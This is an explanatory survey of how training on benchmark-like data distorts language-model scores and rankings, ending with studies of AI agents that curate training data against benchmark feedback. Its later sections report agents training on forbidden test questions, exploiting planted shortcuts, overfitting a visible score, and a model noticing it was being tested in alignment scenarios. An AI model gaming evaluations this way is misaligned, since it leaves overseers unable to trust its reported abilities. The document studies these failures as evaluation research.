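English-centred models are still in use. *Clipstral* (November 2026) compares recent encoders on XM3600, this time with captions in every language. The larger version of TIPSv2 ranked the right match first 58.0% of the time in English and 3.9% on average in the 35 other languages. The Clipstral model, which has fewer parameters, reached 57.8% in English and 59.7% in the others. A model can evidently retrieve well in English without giving up other languages, although XM3600 doesn't test whether Clipstral also recognises a Tehran landmark or a kitchen in a poor household.

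Wider language coverage also has limits. Nguyen and colleagues improved classification by translating captions from other languages into English. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines a model from that work and reports that it did worse on tests of reasoning about pictures than a model of the same design trained only on English captions. The paper attributes this to people everywhere leaving the same things out of captions. The comparison is only suggestive because the two training sets differed in more than language, but a caption in any language is unlikely to mention what is absent from a photo.

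## What a score means when some models trained on test-like data

Most of the experiments so far compared models with the same size, training budget and recipe but different data, so a difference in their scores was evidence about the filter. Someone choosing between models from two companies has none of these controls. Companies rarely publish their training data, and one may have used far more text that resembles the benchmark than the other. A five-point lead could then come from a better model or only from training on more of that text.

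Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation into training. A developer might add questions and answers to the pretraining text, rewrite documents in question form, or choose a data mixture by its benchmark results. The term covers both explicit and implicit targeting, but not training on the test questions themselves. They don't consider the practice misconduct, and they doubt that anyone could detect or ban it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not forbid it, and other athletes took it up. Similarly, they propose giving every language model the same preparation before comparing scores.

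### Newer and older models at equal computation

They tested 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not separately fine-tuned, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, which is a set of school math problems that take several steps of arithmetic. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers' reports from about that time begin to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into pretraining. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

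Newer models tend to use more computation, so a plain comparison of averages would be unfair. The researchers instead fitted

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*New* + *r* + ε,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining computation (estimated as 6*ND*), and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Below a threshold *c*, a model does no better than chance. Above it, accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, at slope α. *New* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, and ε is noise. For two models with the same computation, every term except θ*New* and the noise is identical, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation.

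That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models, which had often scored at chance level, improved a lot, while newer ones improved little. This reduced the gap on each benchmark to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

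If practice on the task explains the lead, then giving practice to some older models and not others should produce a similar lead. The researchers tried this with the older models that had used at least 7 × 10²¹ operations, fine-tuning a copy of each on one pass through the same data:

| Comparison | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
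| Newer and older models, all fine-tuned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The artificial lead was slightly larger than the real one, probably because every model in the practised group had received practice, while some newer models may have had little. To check whether the fine-tuning settings favoured older models, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates for MMLU and did not change the older models' settings. The newer models moved from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

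### Knowledge and multiple-choice technique

A further experiment helps to explain the lead on MMLU. An evaluator can ask the same question in two ways. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and its answer is whichever option it considers the most likely continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options with letters and has to pick one. MMLU normally uses the second format, while the standard versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag use the first. The researchers converted ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag to MMLU's format and measured the gap between newer and older models again:

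| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, all models fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The questions and correct answers are the same throughout, so newer models do not seem to know more science or have better common sense than older models with equal computation, but they are better at answering when the options are listed. In the reverse conversion, their lead on MMLU shrank to less than a point in the cloze format. The effect of format also counts against leaked test questions as the main explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers to ARC would probably have done well in either format.

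A similar effect may explain one of the largest gains in the BETR study, in which Mizrahi and colleagues raised MMLU scores from near chance to 53% by selecting pages for that benchmark. They trained their models with about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models without special practice start to rise above chance on MMLU only at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Practice on 64,000 questions lowered that threshold by a factor of 23, to 5.6 × 10²⁰. The selected pages could therefore have taught the model to use knowledge it would have had anyway. Mizrahi and colleagues could have tested this by briefly fine-tuning the models trained with and without the selected pages, but they did not.

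The moving threshold also matters for forecasts. Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do. On MMLU, fine-tuning on test-like examples removed much of this suddenness. A linear fit to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in the older models' scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

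### Whether the newer models were really better

For MMLU, the explanation based on practice is convincing, because thirty million tokens of quiz questions can't teach a model much of the law, medicine and history that the benchmark covers. GSM8K is harder to interpret. A model that practises on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn school mathematics. The fine-tuning would then have given older models an ability that newer ones already had. The newer models did solve more problems on release, so a parent who wanted help with homework would have been right to prefer them. But the equal scores after fine-tuning show that the ability takes little training to add, which makes the newer models' lead weaker evidence of progress in anything else.

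The researchers also used a causal model to split the lead into the part due to practice on the task and the part due to everything else, such as better architecture or cleaner text. The second part was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2), so the GSM8K results are still compatible with a gain of about six points from other causes. The calculation also assumes that the fine-tuning was long enough for further practice to make no difference, and that practice after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining.

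A newer model can be an improvement for users even if it performs no better than an older one trained with the same amount of computation. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B in these tests, and by the 6*ND* formula the two took similar amounts of computation to train. But Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters, so it takes much less computation to run.

The consequences for rankings are larger. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models at every level of computation, and Pythia, a family of open research models, did no better than chance. Qwen's developers say they include instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's training text probably contains little that resembles either benchmark. After the same fine-tuning, all three families' scores followed nearly the same curve. The best scores at each level of computation had also risen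 since November 2023, but the adjustment made this improvement five to six times smaller.

### Preparing every model before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the adjustment into a general way of ranking models in a follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters each, on 24 benchmarks, including tests of grammar, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They first fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training split, using up to 50,000 examples and five passes. They then chose the best version of each of the 1,464 fine-tuned models using a separate validation set, and ran the test.

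They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

A τ of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they order half the pairs of models the same way, as random rankings would on average. Without preparation, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in opposite orders 24% of the time. With preparation, the average τ was 0.76, and opposite orders fell to 12%. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

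Before preparation, benchmarks that supposedly tested the same skill disagreed almost as much as unrelated ones. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84 after preparation. The most extreme case was NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without listing answer options. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Besides unequal practice, another possible explanation for these results is that heavy fine-tuning turns every benchmark into a test of how fast a model learns from examples, which would make the rankings agree. To test this, the researchers measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and StackExchange posts from 2025, after every model in the study had been released. Among base models, rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after it, with an average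 τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed an order that already existed. The average was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, but instruction tuning generally makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

The researchers also tested how well a single number per model could explain the whole table of scores. The best such number explained 70% of the variation without preparation and 86% with it, and that number rose with pretraining computation. The scores after preparation therefore support treating "general ability" as one quantity more than the unadjusted scores do. However, the largest model was 200 times the size of the smallest, so much of the remaining pattern is probably the difference between tiny models and large ones. Most of the tests were multiple choice. The researchers had also excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement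 in more than a fifth of the models. This was sensible in practice, but it may have removed some of the benchmarks for which the method works least well.

### Performance now and potential after preparation

The researchers call what they measure "model potential", meaning what a model can achieve after preparation for a task. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records needs to know this, because the model with the best score on release may have little left to gain, and a lower-scoring model may overtake it after the same fine-tuning.

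Most people, though, use a model as they find it. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract doesn't benefit if another model could have explained it better after training on 50,000 contracts. For this person, a good model is partly one that is already prepared for common tasks. The ranking by potential also combines the results of 24 specialized versions of each original model, so no single version has to do well on all 24 benchmarks. It doesn't show how much ability each version lost on other tasks during its specialized training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that direct testing is the right way to judge whether a model is ready to use, and present their method as an addition to it.

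Potential is useful to a developer comparing data filters. Suppose the team with the science exam fine-tunes both its 52% model, trained on random pages, and its 61% model, trained on pages like the practice questions. If the two then score 63% and 64%, a few hours of fine-tuning could have replaced most of the filter's benefit, and any loss on contracts would be hard to justify. If they score 60% and 68%, the model learned something from the selected pages that it could not have learned from the practice questions. None of the selection studies described so far made this comparison.

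The method costs more than a direct test, some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many recent benchmarks have no training split. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend that new benchmarks provide one. This would make fair preparation possible, but it would also give developers more material for explicit targeting, since BETR's ranking uses training splits too.

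### New questions of the same kind

Another way to check a score is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces training and evaluation data, had people write new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that needed a similar number of steps. Reviewers checked the problems, and a second person solved each one without seeing the answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed, and the team selected the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private so it would not enter anyone's training data.

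GSM1k closely matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the GSM1k problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models did worse on the new problems, with drops of up to 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Even the models with large drops had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

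Memorised test questions explain part of this. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions, as one would expect if they had seen them in training. But the relationship was moderate, and one of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data very similar to the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Either could fit a model to peculiarities of GSM8K's test questions without training it on them.

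As with the invented science exam, fresh questions can't reveal practice on the general kind of problem. Simple algebra shows why. Split the discrepancy ξ into ξ_kind, which comes from practice with school mathematics problems in general, and ξ_items, which comes from anything peculiar to the questions in GSM8K. Apart from noise,

*M*_old = *G* + ξ_kind + ξ_items,

*M*_new = *G* + ξ_kind,

*M*_old − *M*_new = ξ_items.

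The more closely the new test resembles the old one, the more completely ξ_kind cancels. A small drop in score is therefore good evidence that the model can solve this kind of problem, but not that it reasons well in other subjects.

The same limit applies to searches for test questions in the training data, which remain common. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It checked for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search can find copied or paraphrased tasks, but even if it found none, it would not show how much of a gain comes from practice at command-line tasks as a type.

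Detecting ξ_kind requires a test whose scores it doesn't affect. Changing the format removes the effect of multiple-choice technique, as the conversion of ARC showed, and a far held-out test removes ξ_kind more generally. Fine-tuning all the models instead leaves ξ_kind in every score but makes it roughly equal across models, so it no longer affects the ranking.

### Training on data from Chatbot Arena

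Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. The leaderboard is in principle harder to target than MMLU because there are no fixed questions to memorise, but the prompts may still share recognisable patterns that a developer can train for.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) found that some companies had much more of the data than others, because a company whose models appear more often receives more prompts and votes. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Past prompts also help predict future ones. In a sample of prompts that the AI company Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared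 again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate what such data are worth, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters on three mixtures. They varied the share of examples from Chatbot Arena and filled the rest with Cohere's own data for following instructions, mathematics, code and several languages. Each model trained for the same number of steps. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates below are against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

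| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena and don't carry over to broader ability.

The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second. MMLU consists of exam questions, so it probably wouldn't detect an improvement in explaining, advising or writing. The researchers didn't test the models on open-ended requests from outside the Arena. If the win rate had doubled on those too, it would have shown that the Arena data taught the model to hold better conversations. The small fall on MMLU is also hard to interpret, because the model with 30% Arena data did worse than the one with 70%, and the researchers trained only one model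 on each mixture.

Chatbot Arena's organisers objected to a different part of the argument in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They point out that the experiment used a static set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, with no human votes. They say it is therefore not representative of Chatbot Arena and doesn't support a claim of a 112% gain there. They are right about the figure, because a relative change in win rate against one opponent, as judged by GPT-4o, gives little evidence of how many places a model would climb on the live leaderboard.

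Singh and colleagues defended using Arena-Hard by noting that its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for models fine-tuned on Arena data. Fine-tuning could have taught the models features that GPT-4o rates more highly than human voters do. Goodhart's law applies to Arena-Hard as much as to the Arena, so the experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data improves Arena performance but leaves the size of the effect unknown.

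The two sides also disagree about what a gain would mean. LMArena argues that any sizeable rise in an Arena score has to come from substantial improvements to the model. This is nearly true by definition if the goal is to please the people who vote on the site. Singh and colleagues care about uses that the site represents poorly. Its visitors include many software developers, it limits the length of prompts, and in one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

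Much of the disagreement over data shares is about which models to count as open. LMArena rejects a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gives 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues estimate 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's 40.9%.

### Alignment evaluations

Training on similar data can also weaken alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by not resorting to blackmail in a staged scenario. In an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic uses the term "Goodharting" for when a model learns to do well on such an evaluation so narrowly that the result no longer reflects its behaviour in comparable situations. Anthropic warns that this could happen if developers often change training in response to evaluation results, even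 if the model never trains on the evaluation itself. The company says it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for training, keeps the training data for correcting a problem separate from the test that guides the correction, and reserves its audits and monitoring for a final check. It therefore rates the risk for Mythos Preview as low. Anthropic had earlier withheld full results from a suite of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 for a different reason, which was that the model often remarked that it was being tested, according to a company passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

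## AI agents that curate data with a benchmark score as feedback

Anthropic's warning about Goodharting concerns developers who often change training in response to evaluation results. AI agents can now make such changes by themselves, many times a day. In data curation, the agent is a language model that inspects a dataset, then writes and runs code to filter, repair or reweight it. The agent trains a model on the result using a fixed recipe, gets a benchmark score from an evaluation program, and uses the score to plan its next attempt. This is explicit targeting, because the agent is instructed to raise the score. A search with a surrogate model only predicts the scores of most candidates, whereas the agent trains a model on each one.

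### Seven agents and a hidden test

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven language models curate data and how performance changed outside the target suite. Each model attempted three tasks three times, for a total of 63 runs. A run could last up to 24 hours on one processor and include up to 20 rounds of training. The total data for a run was capped at ten times the maximum for one round, so an agent that ran more than ten rounds had to use smaller datasets in some of them. Every round started from the same model and used the same settings, so only the data differed.

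After each round, the agent received its score on the target suite. It never saw its score on a second, hidden suite. After the run, the researchers took the model with the best target score and tested it on the hidden suite.

In the retrieval task, the agent prepared data for a small embedding model that a search program uses to match queries with passages. For a query *q*, the right passage *p* and a set of wrong passages *n*, the standard form of the training loss is

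−log [ e^(*s*(*q*,*p*)/τ) / (e^(*s*(*q*,*p*)/τ) + Σ e^(*s*(*q*,*n*)/τ)) ],

where *s* is the similarity of two texts and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the right passage becomes more similar to the query than the wrong ones are. The agent started with 818,000 queries, each paired with a right passage, and could use up to 600,000 pairs per round. It had to find useful wrong passages itself. The best ones, called hard negatives, look relevant but don't answer the query. If the agent mistakes a good answer for a hard negative, the model learns to rank good answers lower.

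The score, nDCG@10, looks at the first ten search results and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. If only one passage is relevant, the score is 1/log₂(*k* + 1) when it appears in position *k*, so first place earns 1 and third place earns 0.5. The target suite had five collections that the training data covered, including financial questions, fact-checking and scientific papers. The hidden suite included questions from gaming and Unix forums, claims about the climate, and research on COVID-19. These are the average scores, multiplied by 100:

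| Who selected the data | Target suite | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random pairs) | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.6 | 30.0 |
| Claude-4.7 | 39.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 39.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 39.4 | 29.7 |
| Kimi-3 | 40.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| Human experts | 40.6 | 34.8 |

All seven agents raised the target score but ended with a lower hidden score than random selection. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest target score of the seven and the lowest hidden score. The human experts gained 6.2 points on the target suite and 3.6 on the hidden suite, so the task didn't force a trade-off between the two.

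The pattern is less clear in the individual runs. The run with the highest target score (41.7, by Qwen-3.8-Max) also had the highest hidden score (32.0). Across all 21 runs, the correlation between the two scores is −0.15, or 0.05 without GPT-5.6-Sol's three runs. A developer comparing these datasets by target score would have learned almost nothing about which worked best on the hidden suite.

Three runs per agent are too few for a reliable ranking. Qwen-3.8-Max's hidden scores ranged from 28.1 to 32.0, while the average hidden scores of all agents except GPT-5.6-Sol are within 0.7 points of each other. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Kimi-3 on the target suite is also much smaller than the variation between runs. GPT-5.6-Sol's poor hidden result is harder to attribute to chance, since all three of its runs were among the four with the lowest hidden scores. The agents' overall loss to random selection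 also looks real, although the researchers evaluated random selection and the experts' data only once each. Eighteen of the 21 runs scored below random selection on the hidden suite, and 14 would still do so if random selection's score were one point lower.

### Repairing tool calls and teaching new facts

The tool-use task gave a better result. It concerns function calling, in which a model turns a request such as "Will it rain in Lima tomorrow?" into a correctly written command for a weather program. Yuan and colleagues took about 40,000 examples and damaged 42% of them by deleting or changing arguments, swapping in the wrong function, or attaching a command to the wrong request. The agents had to find these faults and build a set of up to 16,000 examples for fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The hidden suite was part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public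 test of function calling.

For knowledge injection, the researchers used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on text published before 1931. The agents turned Wikipedia text into questions and answers about later people and events. A frozen copy of Talkie received the source text with each question, and the model being trained learned to match the copy's answer probabilities without the text. The target suite had 1,000 questions about later facts, and the hidden suite tested whether the model had kept its older knowledge.

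| Task and suite | Starting point | Averages of the seven agents | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, target | 70.5 | 80.8 to 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Tool use, hidden | 55.2 | 57.3 to 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Knowledge, target | 39.1 | 48.4 to 60.6 | 48.4 |
| Knowledge, hidden | 47.8 | 47.2 to 50.4 | 48.6 |

On tool use, the hidden average rose for every agent, and only one of the 21 runs fell below the starting point. The experts' figures for this task come from data without the deliberate damage, so the agents had repaired or avoided most of the damage's effect. On knowledge injection, average retention rose for three agents and fell for four. Individual runs varied much more than these averages. GPT-5.6-Sol produced both the lowest retention score, 41.9, and the highest, 51.3.

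The results may have differed between tasks because the tasks allowed different kinds of improvement. A command with a missing argument is bad training material for any test of function calling, so repairing it raises both the target and hidden scores. The hidden function-calling test was also similar to the target test. The retrieval pairs had not been deliberately damaged, so an agent could raise its score mainly by changing how much data came from each source and which wrong passages were used. Because the data was limited to 600,000 pairs, adding pairs for the five target collections left less room for others.

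Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and one case counts against a simple version of it. Qwen-3.8-Max increased the share of smaller sources during its best retrieval run, which also had the best hidden score. The quality of the hard negatives may matter as much. Random selection used no specially chosen hard negatives, while the experts searched for them and improved on both suites.

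Longer searches may also have done more harm. GPT-5.6-Sol used 15 to 19 rounds per retrieval run, while the other agents used 5 to 14. But the two shortest runs, with five and six rounds, also had below-average hidden scores. Because total data was capped, GPT-5.6-Sol's extra rounds required smaller datasets, averaging at most 400,000 pairs. The researchers measured the hidden score only for the model selected at the end of each run, so the loss could have built up gradually or been there from the first round. Testing the model from every round would show which happened.

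The agents did learn what affects the target score. In a separate retrieval run, GPT-5.6-Sol had to predict each target score before training, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.64 points. The run didn't require predictions for other kinds of search, so it doesn't show whether the agent could have foreseen the loss of performance on them.

### A preference for small changes

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how agents search in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* In the main task of their test environment, Curation-Bench, an agent chooses 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After each of ten rounds, the agent gets the fine-tuned model's scores on eight benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 33.7, slightly higher than two published selection methods, which averaged 33.3 and 33.2.

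Ten randomly selected datasets averaged 31.9, and the best scored 32.5. Reporting only the best would show an apparent gain of 0.6 points without any strategy. Kang and colleagues therefore compare the agents with the best random dataset, which reduces Claude Code's gain from 1.8 points to 1.2.

A language model labeled every round and classified only 27% of Claude Code's rounds as trying a new type of strategy. Most of the others adjusted something the agent had already tried, such as the proportions of the sources. In one run, the first dataset balanced the image sources, left out all text-only conversations, and scored 33.1. Two rounds later the agent put 500 of those conversations back, got its lowest score of the run, 32.1, and discarded that version. The last three versions it kept scored 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74. The scores of random datasets have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points,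 so the final two improvements could easily be noise.

Dropping the text-only conversations was a reasonable response to the feedback. But all eight benchmarks are for models that work with images, so scores would hardly fall if a model got worse at ordinary conversation.

The researchers tried to make the agents explore more widely. Giving Claude Code a list of strategies increased the share of rounds with a new type of strategy to 43%, but the best score stayed the same. Requiring it to adapt a published method in every round raised the share to 67% and the best score from 34.0 to 34.9. In another experiment, average scores kept rising when the researchers extended the search from 10 rounds to 50. All of these scores are on the target suite. Kang and colleagues list overfitting to visible evaluations among the agents' common failures and recommend hidden tests.

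### How sensible edits add up

An agent that prefers small edits can still over-optimise, because small edits can accumulate. In the earlier invented example, a budget of 100 units of data is divided between skills A and B, *x* units for a skill give a level of √*x*, and the benchmark measures only A. An agent starts with an even split. In each round it moves five units from B to A, sees the benchmark score rise, and keeps the change.

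| Edits kept | Units for A and B | Benchmark (A) | Broad capability (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 55 and 45 | 7.42 | 14.12 |
| 3 | 65 and 35 | 8.06 | 13.98 |
| 8 | 90 and 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 10 | 100 and 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The first edit raises A by 0.35 and lowers the total by only 0.02, which is worthwhile for anyone who cares somewhat more about A. The tenth edit is the same size but lowers the total by 1.98. A team that can run only three trials stops while the loss is still small, but an agent with 20 rounds can reach the tenth edit through decisions that each agree with the feedback.

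Running many trials adds much less selection pressure when each one starts afresh. If the candidate datasets are independent and their scores are normally distributed, the best of 3 is expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the average, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. An agent that builds each new dataset on the last successful one can go beyond the range of the original candidates. It can keep changing the data in the same direction until it reaches a dataset that nobody would have proposed at the start.

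### When repeated use of a validation set misleads

Repeated trials can also produce gains that come from chance features of the test questions. In theory, a validation score could become almost meaningless after enough use. This has been less of a problem with human researchers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Accuracy dropped, but models that scored higher on the old tests mostly scored higher on the new ones too. A study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions found little serious overfitting to the public leaderboards.

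Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, asked whether the same is true of AI agents. On eight tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and language modelling, an agent based on Claude Opus edited a training script, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. The agents mostly changed the model and training method instead of the data. The researchers kept a holdout set of the same kind of data, which the agents never saw. Validation and holdout results stayed close throughout the search on all eight tasks.

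Their explanation is that a good strategy takes few words to describe. Whenever the agent reached a new best score, another copy of Claude summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, which left little room for details about individual validation questions. A fresh agent then received the summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the first agent's code. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

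In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. It did at least as well on the holdout data as an agent that received exact scores. This kind of feedback also allows a guarantee. With at most *T* rounds, the number of possible feedback histories up to the *j*th improvement is

*N*ⱼ = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1),

the number of ways to place the later improvements among the remaining rounds. If the agent's other random choices are fixed, each history leads to one particular model. With *n* validation examples, and for a measure between 0 and 1 such as accuracy, the validation score then differs from the true score by at most

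ε = √(ln(2*N*ⱼ/δⱼ) / 2*n*),

except with probability δⱼ. For 5,000 examples, 50 rounds, seven improvements and an overall error probability of 5%, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The number of possible histories has grown from one to about 14 million, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the logarithm. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores in these runs were at most 1.9 points.

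The protection disappeared when the researchers made some tasks easier to overfit, gave agents direct access to the validation examples, and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents working from a short summary could not reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so trying to reproduce a result this way is a useful check for overfitting, with some false alarms.

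Repeated use of a validation set therefore seems fairly safe when the set is large, the agent sees only scores, and the final use involves the same kind of data. Data curation often breaks the last condition. Validation and holdout examples in this study came from the same source, so comparing scores on them can detect gains that come from fitting noise, but not narrow coverage. The instruction "Double the share of finance questions" fits easily into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent could use it to reproduce the gain on new finance questions, but following it could still make the model worse at searching a Unix forum.

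### Agents that trained on evaluation data

Some agents have raised scores more simply, by training on test questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100 processor to improve a base model's score on a particular benchmark. The agents could choose their own data and methods but were not allowed to train on the test questions. When the researchers extended the study to more agents, an automated audit flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Some cases looked deliberate, but others may have been mistakes, since the public copy of one benchmark labels its evaluation questions "train". The researchers gave flagged runs the score of the untrained base model.

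This is contamination, which has a more direct remedy than targeting does. A team can keep the evaluation data out of the agent's reach and search the training set for copies of it. Even with both steps in place, an agent that sees only scores can still shift the training data towards the test.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents artificial prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public test score but failed on a hidden test. In runs scored by accuracy, the median drop on the hidden test was 25 percentage points when language-model judges decided that the agent had cheated, and half a point when they decided it had not. The judges could see the hidden scores, so the contrast is partly circular, but the small drop in runs judged free of cheating agrees with the results of Bertran and colleagues.

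PostTrainBench also includes results that look like successful targeting. One agent's version of Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's instruction-tuned version. Google built its version for many purposes, while the agent had a single goal. Rank and colleagues expect the agent's model to be less general, but they didn't measure its other abilities.

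### Keeping the final test out of the loop

Researchers who build such systems increasingly separate the score that guides the search from the one they report. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study on recordings of Quran recitation, recommends judging final results on data that the search loop never uses, because a gain on its first metric could have come from either a better algorithm or more overfitting. Intuition didn't help the researchers either, since they had predicted that the solution from OpenAI's Codex would transfer poorly to new data, but its core algorithm transferred best.

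*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a stricter setup for research agents. The researchers keep the examples that guide the search fixed and hidden from the agent, and use a separate set to choose the final submission. After 24 hours of search, the chosen submission was about four percentile-rank points below the one with the best test result, and the gap was slightly smaller after 72 hours.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CURATEEVO*, applied this separation to data curation. Their system trains a model with four billion parameters to carry out tasks with software tools. After each round, GPT-5.4 examines the model's failures on a set of development tasks and rewrites the code that prepares the training data. It tries to maximise

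*J* = *P* − λ*C*,

where *P* is performance on the development tasks, *C* measures the amount of training data, and λ sets the penalty for using more. After three rounds, the researchers tested the model on three public benchmarks that had no part in the search. With human-annotated data, it averaged 50.3, which is 3.2 points above the average of the best earlier results on each benchmark. With raw logs of user sessions, the lead was 2.7 points.

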